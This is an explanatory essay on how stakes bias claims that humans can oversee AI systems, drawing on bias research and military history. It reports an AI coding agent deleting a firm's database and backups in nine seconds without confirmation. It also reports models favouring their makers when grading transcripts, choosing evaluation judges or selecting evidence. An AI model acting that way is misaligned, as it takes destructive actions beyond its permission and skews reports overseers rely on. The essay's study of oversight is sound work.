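# How institutional self-interest biases judgements about whether people can oversee AI systems

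## What does it mean to say that people can oversee an AI system, and who gains from the answer?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and can correct, stop or reverse it, either while it runs or afterwards. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, and many companies and public bodies rely on it as a safeguard. A feasibility claim is a statement that oversight of a given system can or cannot work under stated conditions. The organisations best placed to make such a claim often have a stake in the answer, because they build, buy or run the system, or expect to lose work to it. That stake may systematically bias their judgement, whether or not the people judging are aware of it.

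### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms that many writers use interchangeably. They describe control as operational. People put it in place before the system acts or exercise it while the system acts, through measures such as a programmed limit, a shutdown procedure or a person who must approve each step. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and includes audits, accident reports and appeals against automated decisions. Oversight can prevent harm only through some control, since an alarm doesn't prevent harm if nobody can intervene.

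Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight. Ordinary usage of "oversight" is looser. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a broad definition, which is monitoring a system and intervening in it to make harm less likely and less severe. In this sense, control is part of oversight. Bank staff who reverse a fraudulent transfer the next morning have overseen the payment system, although they did not control that payment. A company can therefore truthfully say that people oversee its product when nobody could have stopped any particular action, and a listener may well think that somebody could have.

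A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the first arrangement as stronger but slower, and prone to rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It describes the second as faster but dependent on vigilance, which fades. It also calls approval of every action impossible for an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a long series of steps, but this is too strong because coding agents often ask their users for approval. Users do tire of answering, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found in 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, in some cases by switching off prompts that numbered in the hundreds per session.

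### The parts of a feasibility claim

The claim that people can oversee a system implies at least five things. The overseer has enough time, the competence to interpret signs of trouble and choose a remedy, and the authority to intervene. Those signs exist, arrive early enough and stand out from other information. There are also enough overseers to cover the volume of work and the hours of the day. Gaube and colleagues add willingness, which depends on the employer as much as on the person, because a productivity target that rewards quick acceptance of the system's output discourages people from stopping it. The claim fails if any one of these conditions is missing, for example if a skilled reviewer lacks permission to halt the system.

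The time condition is the easiest to write down:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible**

Both times are measured from the first sign of trouble. An incident in April 2026 illustrates the calculation. A coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. Jer Crane, the firm's founder, wrote that one command to Railway, the company hosting the data, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent asked nobody to confirm. According to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a deletion ordered this way ran at once and could not be undone, whereas customers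 who deleted something through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it.

Suppose that an attentive engineer needs one minute to notice such a deletion, five to understand it, one to decide and three to act. These figures are invented, but they are not slow. They add up to 600 seconds, about 67 times the nine seconds available, and training will not close that gap. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands like the agent's, so the same engineer now has 2,880 minutes to do ten minutes' work. The engineer has enough time because Railway moved the deadline, although neither the agent nor the engineer has improved. The condition still fails for a firm whose staff are away for 63 hours, from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning.

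The right-hand side of the formula is also harder to know than the nine-second figure suggests. Railway's first messages indicated that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but two days after the deletion Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered it. Railway could reverse the loss of the records but not the outage of more than 30 hours, during which rental businesses had no access to their bookings. A feasibility claim that does not specify the harm has no definite deadline, so whoever makes the claim can pick a convenient one later.

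### What people assume and what they measure

The US nuclear regulator has worked out in detail what evidence is needed for a comparable claim, that operators can act in time. US rules for older plants require duplicate shutdown equipment to be physically protected from fire, for example by a barrier that holds for three hours. Some owners request an exemption because, they say, operators can go to the equipment and work it by hand. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), written for staff who judge these requests, divides the time operators need into diagnosis time and implementation time and calls for a timed demonstration. The plant should pick the crew at random, and not only from crews fresh out of training. It should use the minimum staffing and leave the tools where they are normally kept. A crew that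 succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable. To show reliability, the owner also needs spare time to allow for locked doors, stiff valves, smoke and differences between crews.

Claims about AI rarely come with evidence of this kind. Manheim and Homewood judged in 2025 that measures of meaningful oversight were still rudimentary. Google DeepMind had argued in a formal safety case that its models were unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the objection that the case relied on human oversight without specifying what the overseers would do, and that the models might produce more output than people could realistically review.

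Oversight also requires information, which people tend to take for granted. In 31 of the 290 file-damage reports, users had approved an action based on a prompt that left out information they needed. Typically the prompt showed a command but not its effect on their files. These numbers do not give a failure rate for approval in general, because damage reports cannot show how often a prompt saved somebody's work. Overseers' competence may also decline over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing erodes the skills it requires, since people who mostly watch get little practice for the rare emergency. If that is right, a test of newly trained staff overstates what the same staff can do some years later.

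Most of this can be measured. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that would support a claim that humans really approve an agent's actions: how long they take over each approval, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch wrong proposals planted by a tester. If the system acts first and hands over to a person when it runs into difficulty, the tester would measure how long that person takes to gain competent control. An approver who never rejects anything may be supervising an excellent system or may have stopped reading, and the tester can use the planted errors to find out which.

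When nobody has measured how well oversight works, someone has to estimate it, and their interests can influence the estimate. Manheim and Homewood suggest scoring oversight by multiplying the share of cases that overseers cover, the share of failures they detect and the share they repair. With invented but moderate values of 90%, 80% and 75%, the score is 54%, so oversight deals with about half of all failures. An optimist who puts each value ten percentage points higher gets 77%, and a pessimist who puts each ten points lower gets 36%. No single estimate would look unreasonable to a reviewer, yet the optimist's score is more than twice the pessimist's.

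### Four kinds of stake

An organisation may have a role, a product, a budget or staff numbers at stake in the answer, and each can favour either answer. Railway assures customers that its official connection for AI tools offers only predefined actions, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". In *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026), Snowflake, a data company that sells backup protection, warns that one mistake by an agent can delete a database and its backups faster than people can react. On staff numbers, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that general-purpose AI delivers the promised automation only to the extent that the organisation relaxes oversight, because real checking takes the time and expertise that the purchase was supposed to free. A police force that has promised both the savings and the checking therefore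 has a reason to believe that light checking is enough. Apart from the two companies, the examples in the table are hypothetical. They show which answer an incentive favours, but not that anyone gave in to it.

| Stake | Pushes towards "oversight works" | Pushes towards "oversight cannot work" |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A compliance officer's post consists of approving the system's output | A radiologist would have to hand decisions over to the system |
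| Product | Abdelwahab, for Railway: agents on the official connection cannot go rogue | Snowflake, selling backups: agents' mistakes outrun human reaction |
| Budget | A plant owner can rely on operators and avoid paying for a fire barrier | A research institute seeks a grant to solve the oversight problem |
| Headcount | A police force has promised savings and says that fewer officers can check everything | A union says that a smaller team could not check the output, so the posts must stay |

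An organisation with a stake may lean towards optimism, pessimism or both, so knowing that it has a stake is not enough to tell which way it leans. The title of Railway's post has an alarming first sentence and a reassuring second one, and a company that sells guardrails can use both. Critics of a technology also have stakes, as the institute and the union in the table do, and leaning towards pessimism is as much a bias as leaning towards optimism.

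### Lies, biases and errors

Suppose a vendor states that a supervisor can halt its agent within 30 seconds, when the true figure is two minutes. If the manager who wrote the sentence had seen the two-minute result, the statement is a lie, meaning that the speaker believes it to be false. Or the engineers may have run twenty trials and discarded the six slowest because those supervisors "weren't concentrating", without asking whether the fastest ones had been unusually alert. This is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. The engineers believe their number, so the result is biased even though they didn't intend to deceive anyone. Or someone may have misread a log and started the clock 90 seconds late. This is an honest error, and the same carelessness could have started the clock too early and made the product look worse.

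An honest error, a biased judgement and a lie can all produce the same published sentence, so one wrong figure cannot settle which of them occurred. A long series of figures can help, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, while biased judgements and lies tend to fall on the side that suits the speaker. Psychologists have measured this effect of bias in experiments. To tell a lie from a bias, an investigator needs evidence of what the speaker believed at the time, such as internal messages or unpublished test results. Selective reporting, in which an organisation publishes the favourable tests and leaves out the rest, could come from either. Saying "we sincerely believed it" is therefore a reply to an accusation of lying, but not to one of bias.

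A speaker's stake in a claim does not show that the claim is false. Inferring that it does is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a statement by its origin when the origin does not settle whether the statement is true. For example, Snowflake had backups to sell when it wrote that an agent can destroy a database faster than people can react, but an agent at PocketOS had just done so in nine seconds.

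A speaker's stake in the answer makes their unsupported word weaker evidence. In a hypothetical set of 200 AI systems, people can oversee 100. Vendors, who have every reason to be reassuring, vouch for 98 of those 100 and 95 of the others. A vendor's assurance therefore raises the chance that people can oversee a given system only from 50% to 51% (98 in 193). A tester with nothing to gain, who vouches for 90 of the first group and 20 of the second, raises it to 82%. The vendor's assurance is almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the chance below 50%, as it would if a stake were a sign of falsehood. For the same reason, statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more trust. Railway had little to gain from admitting that its deletion command had no undo, so the admission is easier to believe than its assurance about rogue agents. Whether that assurance is true depends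 on what the predefined actions allow an agent to do, which anyone with access can test.

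## How does a stake change a technical judgement, and by how much?

A stake can affect what an organisation tests, how its staff read the results, which results it publishes and whom it hires to do the work. Most of these effects can occur without dishonesty. Researchers have measured several of them in law, medicine and public works, and in 2026 in AI models judging their own makers. Very few of these measurements directly concern human oversight of AI, so each applies to it only to the extent that the work is similar.

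### Reading the evidence from one side

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want a conclusion cannot simply adopt it. They need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search their memory and the evidence for support. Finding it makes them feel objective. In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine endangers women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. The claimed risk did not apply to men, and their consumption made no such difference.

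People also need a plausible case for the conclusion they want, which limits how far a stake can shift their judgement. An engineer who hopes that supervisors can stop a system in time will struggle to maintain that they can if timed tests show them acting too late. Claims about oversight leave more room for motivated reasoning when the evidence is mixed and nobody decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

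People who know a product well may have good grounds to expect it to work, so an optimistic reading does not prove a motive. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tried to separate background knowledge from motivated reasoning by giving four AI agents identical synthetic health records under different labels. The agents were more likely to conclude that an exposure caused throat cancer when it was labelled alcohol than when it was labelled COVID-19 vaccination. Sensible background knowledge could explain that difference. Motivated reasoning would also affect how the agents did the analysis, for example by making them search longer after an unwelcome result or switch to another statistical method. Yang found suggestive signs of this, mostly in the medical task. The same check works on people: a test log showing that a team repeated tests only after failures is better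 evidence of motivated reasoning than an optimistic report is.

Merely being assigned a side in a dispute can bias how people judge it. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a car driver. Pairs of participants, one acting for each side, read the same file and guessed what the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When they knew their role before reading, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the defendants'. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and the share of pairs that failed to settle was 6% instead of 28%. Most of the bias apparently arose while people were reading the file.

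Telling participants about the bias did not reduce it. In a further experiment, each participant listed the weaknesses of their own case, and the gap shrank from about $21,800 to about $4,700. These participants had a few dollars at stake for an hour or so, whereas an engineer may have a career at stake for years. But an engineer who doubts a number can run another trial, which the participants could not do. We can therefore infer little about AI companies from the dollar amounts. The finding about timing is more useful because it suggests that a reviewer should read test results before learning which answer the client wants.

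Professional training does not remove the effect. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid more than a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group gave higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was smaller on a scale that mostly counts facts, such as age and past convictions, than on one that requires a judgement of character. A reviewer's opinion that supervisors have "adequate situational awareness" resembles the second scale, so the reviewer's employer matters more than it would for a timed demonstration of the kind the US nuclear regulator calls for, which resembles the first.

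### Gradual concessions and like-minded staff

Auditors check a company's accounts, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that such auditors become lenient gradually and seldom decide to betray the public. They accept one debatable figure to keep a client content, then judge the next figure against it. The article builds a theory from earlier research and does not measure how lenient auditors become. The theory implies that auditors would be stricter if clients no longer chose and paid them, a prediction researchers later tested in the Indian state of Gujarat.

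A hypothetical example shows how small concessions add up. A safety reviewer requires that a supervisor can halt a system within 30 seconds. At each of the next five releases, the developer slightly misses the limit and the reviewer raises it by 10%. The limit is now 48 seconds, although the reviewer added less than five seconds each time. This mechanism should carry over well to AI companies, which release new versions every few months and usually assess each one by comparison with the last. A reviewer who compares each release with the original limit will notice the drift.

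An organisation can also get a biased answer from unbiased people, through its choice of whom to hire. Suppose nine equally careful engineers estimate how many of a system's failures its supervisors would catch, and their honest answers run from 50% to 90% in steps of five, with an average of 70%. A manager who hires the three most optimistic, perhaps because they seem to understand the product, gets a team whose average is 85%. A campaign group that hires the three most pessimistic gets 55%. Neither team has distorted the evidence, so training them to avoid motivated reasoning would not help. Murrie and colleagues' experiment assigned experts to sides at random, which ruled out this kind of selection. Real lawyers can look for an expert who already agrees with them, so the gap between opposing experts is likely to be wider in real cases.

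### Choosing the test

The person who designs a test can favour an answer without misreporting anything. A developer might measure how quickly supervisors respond to a problem at ten in the morning, when each has one screen to watch and has been warned that something will go wrong within the hour. The times would be accurate, but they would not show how quickly the same people would respond at four in the morning with twelve screens.

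The best-documented example comes from drug companies. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected trials that directly compared newer antipsychotic drugs, 33 of them sponsored by a manufacturer. In 90% of those 33, the reported outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. The article's title describes the result: *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The three drugs cannot all be better than each other, so the explanation must lie in choices such as the doses, the patients and the outcomes the sponsors emphasised.

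The average effect of sponsorship is smaller. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on drug and device studies for the medical evidence network Cochrane. It found that industry-funded studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). They also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions agreed less well with their own results. At a ratio of 1.27, if half of the independent studies of a treatment were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be too.

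The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who receives which treatment. A reviewer who only checks whether the developer carried out a test properly will therefore miss much of the problem. However, companies may fund trials of the more promising drugs, in which case part of the 1.27 reflects a good choice of drugs rather than bias.

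Drug studies are still worth reading when sponsorship raises the share of favourable results from 50% to 64%. They are far more informative than the assurances of the hypothetical AI vendor, who vouched for 95 of the 100 systems that people could not oversee. But drug companies must submit their trials to regulators, while the tests behind AI companies' claims about oversight are less strict and less standardised. The medical ratio is probably better read as a sign of how much bias remains under regulation than as an estimate for AI. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for claims about oversight.

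### Reporting only the passes

Suppose a test of oversight passes 90% of the time if oversight works and 30% of the time if it does not. If the test is run once and the result is reported whatever the outcome, a reported pass is three times as likely if oversight works as if it does not. A reader who previously thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing a pass, put the chance that oversight works at 75%.

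Now suppose the developer runs five such tests and reports only a pass. If oversight works, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.1⁵, or almost 100%. If oversight does not work, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The developer is likely to have a pass to report either way, so such a report is only about 1.2 times as likely if oversight works as if it does not.

| Tests run, with one pass reported | Chance of having a pass if oversight works | Chance of having a pass if it does not | Ratio | Reader's belief, starting at 50% |
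|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

The missing results can matter far more than the published one. If one of the five tests passed and four failed, the full record favours "it does not work" by about 800 to 1. If four passed and one failed, it favours "it works" by about 12 to 1, which is much stronger support than a single pass with the other results unknown. A developer whose system works therefore gains by publishing its occasional failures, provided readers know how many tests were run. The calculation assumes the tests are independent. Five trials with the same supervisor in the same room tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than five independent trials.

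In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could count the missing results because manufacturers had registered 74 antidepressant trials with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 remained unpublished, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and three were published with results that matched the agency's judgement. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the agency judged 51% of all the registered trials positive. Making the same correction to a claim about AI oversight requires knowing how many tests the company started, and a company can leave that number out of an otherwise accurate report.

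### Forecasts and deliberate misstatement

Many claims about oversight are forecasts. For example, a company predicts how many supervisors a system will need, and what they will cost, before it has built or bought the system. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined forecasts with a similar purpose, comparing the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Almost nine projects out of ten cost more than estimated. Actual costs were on average 28% higher than the estimates, and 45% higher for railways. The estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

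Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded that the planners had deliberately misrepresented the costs to win approval. They reasoned that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink with experience. The estimates did tend to be too low, but this does not prove that the planners lied. Planners may sincerely underestimate difficulties. Governments may also produce the pattern by how they choose projects. If a ministry receives many honest estimates, some too high and some too low, and builds whatever looks cheapest, most of its projects will run over budget.

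The planner Martin Wachs found more direct evidence of deliberate misstatement in interviews with engineers and economists, who described revising their forecasts because their superiors disliked the numbers. An AI company or public body that needs approval for a system has the same temptation to understate the cost of supervising it. The risk is greatest before approval, when nobody can check the figure.

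*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), shows why it is risky to infer a forecaster's stake from the direction of its errors. It compares the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations, mainly on the environment and safety at work. The prediction of total cost was too high for 14 rules, too low for three and roughly right for the rest. Most of these predictions came from the regulatory agencies, which had a reason to make their own rules look cheap, yet people often cite such figures as evidence that industry exaggerates the burden of regulation.

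The agencies' estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often about right, and the wrong ones were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Their estimates of the total cost were too high largely because they overestimated how much pollution the rules would remove. Some firms, for example, did not comply. Where a rule let firms choose the cheapest way to cut pollution, unexpected inventions also lowered the cost. Someone who predicts that human oversight would make an AI product unaffordable could make a similar error. Engineers may find cheaper methods once a rule requires oversight, as Railway did when it applied an existing delay to commands from agents. The predicted cost may then prove too high even if the person predicting it has nothing to gain.

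### Who is certain, and what nobody measures

Psychological experiments study individuals, but knowledge is also spread unevenly within organisations. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate, describes how confidence in the accuracy figures varied. The people who produced the figures were rather uncertain about them because they knew how much the results depended on assumptions and on the test range. Opponents of the missile programmes, including supporters of bomber aircraft, were uncertain too. People in between, such as managers and officials who were committed to the missiles but had not done the measuring, were the most confident. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the certainty trough.

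MacKenzie offered the trough as a rough sketch and did not calculate how much certainty differs between groups. For AI, it suggests that a sales director will be more certain than the engineer who timed the supervisors that they can stop an agent. The sales director need not be lying, because the engineer's reservations may have been left out of the summary before it reached the director. A reader can check for this by asking the person who ran the trials what would make the result fail.

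In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the political scientist Lynn Eden explains why American planners left fire out of their predictions of nuclear damage for decades. Planners in the Second World War had concentrated on destroying particular targets by blast. Their successors developed detailed methods for predicting the blast damage of nuclear weapons, but considered fire too unpredictable to include. Eden argues that large weapons would often destroy more by fire than by blast. Leaving fire out made each weapon look weaker and so made a larger arsenal look necessary. An air force might welcome that, but Eden attributes the omission to routine. The planners had data, formulas and experts for blast but far fewer for fire, so they continued to think fire damage couldn't be calculated.

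A company may record every time a supervisor stops its AI system, because pressing the stop button creates a log entry, while harmful actions that no supervisor notices go unrecorded. After two years the company has thousands of recorded interventions and hardly any recorded misses, and its staff sincerely believe that oversight works. A stake may have influenced the original choice of what to log, but the error persists after everyone with that stake has left. Outside reviewers who receive only the log will make the same mistake. The company could estimate how often supervisors miss harmful actions by planting errors and counting how many go unnoticed.

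### Do AI models favour their makers?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to check their own models. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator searched transcripts for signs of hidden motives and Claude grouped the findings, which people then reviewed. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford was concerned that Anthropic had used an earlier model to debug the software for that model's own evaluation. If a model's judgements are biased towards its maker, an assessment could contain that bias even if none of the company's staff share it.

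Some models discuss their makers more kindly than they discuss other companies. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They compared how each company's models treated its own scandals and other companies' scandals, adjusting for how bad each story was and how gentle each model was in general. A score of 0 means equal treatment, and 1 means wholly favourable answers about the maker and wholly unfavourable ones about everybody else. The score was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

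These scores do not show why the models are partial. A company may deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it may do so by accident, for instance by using training text that its employees wrote. At each of the four companies whose models were partial, the newest model was the least partial. Finke and Casper point out that this could be due to progress, chance or a greater ability to recognise a test.

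A model's choice of evidence can also favour its maker. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a user who asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known article on making dull work more interesting in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was offering the new job, and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. Its summaries of the article were also more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. This resembles the selective search that Kunda described, but similar output does not show that a similar process produced it. OpenAI's models showed no such bias in this test, and Google's were slightly biased against Google.

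Grading matters more for safety assessments, and there the measured effects are mostly small:

- Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as unauthorised actions. The grades were about 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when the prompt attributed the transcript to Claude instead of another company's model.
- *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents act, used three models as judges. Replacing the judge that shared a maker with the agent under test changed the share of actions rated safe by at most 2.0 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. Two of the three judges stayed the same, however, and this would dilute any effect.
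- Betley and colleagues attached false author labels to answers that a single model had written. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's coding agent preferred the answer labelled as Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26%, where chance would give 25% each. The agents' reports to the user never mentioned the labels.

Grading a transcript 0.1 points too leniently changes the verdict only if its score is within 0.1 points of the pass mark. Such leniency matters little in a single clear case, but more for a company that grades thousands of borderline ones. The figure comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in it but had little to gain from publishing evidence of a bias in its own model.

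The choice of judge showed a much larger effect. *The Quiet Bundling*, an account of about 3,600 decisions by coding agents, found that the agents were no more lenient towards code labelled with their own company's name. But when asked to design an evaluation system, in scenarios that included AI safety review, they nearly always chose their own company's model as the judge when free to choose. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time inside Anthropic's coding product, even when the prompt recommended a competitor, but only 7% of the time without the product's added instructions. Most of the preference therefore came from the product, and a test of the model alone would have missed it.

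A model may also prefer text that resembles its own, even when it isn't told who wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared judges from several families of openly available models, and every family favoured its own members' answers. Adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced this preference by 61%, which suggests that familiarity explains much of it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices by older models between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. These models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance, but they shared a strong preference for AI-written text in general.

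When models work together, they may also treat models from their own family differently from others. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured how often models helped or comforted other AI agents, and found differences of up to 13 percentage points between the two groups. Claude and Gemini treated their own families better, while Grok treated its own worse. This matters if one model has to report another's misconduct, but Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that being considerate towards another model makes a model cover up for it.

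A company can easily remove part of the bias by hiding names from the judge. When Betley and colleagues told the coding agents to load only the questions and answers, and not the column of names, the preference for particular labels disappeared. Hiding names does not make the text less familiar to the judge, so it is also useful to add a judge from another company. If all the available judges favour AI-written text, though, changing the company will not help with a safety report that a model drafted. People will then have to grade a sample of the same material to measure how far the models' verdicts differ from theirs.

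## How have armed services judged technology that threatened their own roles?

Armed services have repeatedly had to judge inventions that would change who aims a gun, who can fire a nuclear weapon or who counts as a pilot. The officers judging them often held the roles that would change. Most of these disputes ended long ago, so the officers' judgements can be checked against later events, which is not yet possible for claims about this year's AI systems. The officers had an obvious stake in each case, but they also had other reasons for being wrong, and were sometimes partly right.

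### Continuous-aim gunfire

Before 1898, the sailor who aimed a naval gun, known as the pointer, fixed the barrel at the angle for the estimated range and waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. He had to decide to fire slightly early to allow for his reaction time. The historian Elting Morison (1950) describes how the British captain Percy Scott changed this on HMS Scylla. Scott noticed that one pointer was working the elevating wheel back and forth to follow the target as the ship rolled. He altered the gears so that every pointer could do the same, and mounted the telescopic sight so that the recoil no longer drove it into the pointer's eye. Scylla's yearly gunnery score rose sixfold in 1899, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2017).

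William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott in China. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office, records that Sims's ship then easily outshot the rest of the Asiatic Fleet. Over two years Sims sent 13 official reports to Washington. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's guns, did not answer until Sims began sending copies to other officers. Its chief then replied that American equipment was about as good as British, so any fault must lie with the crews, whom the ships' officers had to train. He added that continuous-aim firing was impossible, because in the Bureau's experiments five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not produce enough power to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

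The Bureau had carried out these experiments on solid ground, at the Washington Navy Yard. That made them useless for settling the question, because the effort of keeping a gun on target has two main parts:

**effort = (the gun's inertia × how quickly its rotation speeds up or slows down) + friction**

On land, the men had to swing several tons of metal up and down, starting and stopping it each time, so they had to overcome a lot of inertia. At sea, a gun that stays on a distant target hardly rotates. The ship rolls around it, while the barrel tends to keep pointing the same way, as Newton's first law predicts. The crew turn the gear to let the ship move past the gun, and most of their effort goes into overcoming friction. Even a failure at sea with standard American gear would have shown only that the gear needed changing, which Sims had already reported. Meanwhile, crews on Scott's ships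 and on some American ones were doing what the Bureau called impossible.

Sims wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt and became the Navy's Inspector of Target Practice in 1902. According to Morison, in 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and made two hits in total, both in the sails. Six years later, one gunner at the same range hit a target of 75 by 25 feet 15 times in a minute. That is nearly 190 times as many hits per minute, but it compares five ships with a single gunner who was presumably among the best. Morison puts the overall gain in accuracy in the British and American navies at about 3,000% in six years, without giving a source. An account from the U.S. Naval Institute gives more than 1,000% for some ships. Better sights and regular competitions also contributed, so continuous aim does not explain the whole improvement.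 But even a much smaller gain would contradict the claim that the method could not work.

The Bureau was mainly defending its own equipment. Its staff had designed what Sims was criticising, and if that equipment was at fault, the Bureau was responsible for years of bad shooting. Morison thinks a wider attachment to the Navy's way of life mattered more. After 1903, gunnery officers, whom others had taken lightly, became some of the most important people on a ship, and promotions soon reflected their new importance.

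The best innocent explanation is that the Navy honestly did not believe the reports. An obscure lieutenant 8,000 miles away was describing results far outside anyone's experience, and the Navy had just won a war against Spain with the old method, even though only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. There were also technical grounds for doubt. Naval Gazing notes that continuous aim worked only for guns of up to about 9.2 inches, because crews could not elevate heavier ones fast enough to follow the ship's roll. Leary (1921), a naval officer, blamed the earlier neglect of gunnery on a lack of money and of interest from Congress in *Gunnery and Turret Design*. He also described turret explosions on four battleships between 1903 and 1907, as crews tried to shoot faster under the new system. These explosions gave some officers a serious reason for wanting to abandon the new target practices.

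None of this explains why the Bureau chose the test it did. It had tested a six-inch gun, well within the range where the method worked, and its objection concerned muscle power rather than safety. Anyone at the Bureau who honestly doubted the method could have watched one of Sims's target practices.

The response of another office also suggests that the Bureau's stake mattered. The Bureau of Navigation, which had not designed the guns, ignored Sims's reports at first too. But Hone (2013) points out in *A WWI Naval Officer's Story* that it had issued new instructions for gunnery training in September 1900, and that its chief, Henry Taylor, later helped Sims to become inspector. Hone, a former member of the Naval War College faculty, finds Morison's work too focused on Sims. Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, likewise gives much of the credit for modernising the Navy to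 Albert Niblack, who was inspector before Sims. Resistance was therefore less widespread than the familiar story of one rebel against a whole navy suggests, and the flat denial came from the office whose work Sims was attacking.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The Bureau of Ordnance said that a new method could not work, but when electronic locks for nuclear weapons appeared around 1960, American commanders objected that the locks would get in the way. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised nuclear matters for Congress, inspected NATO bases and recommended such devices to the president. The fear at the time, as quoted by the National Security Archive, was of "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear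 weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way.

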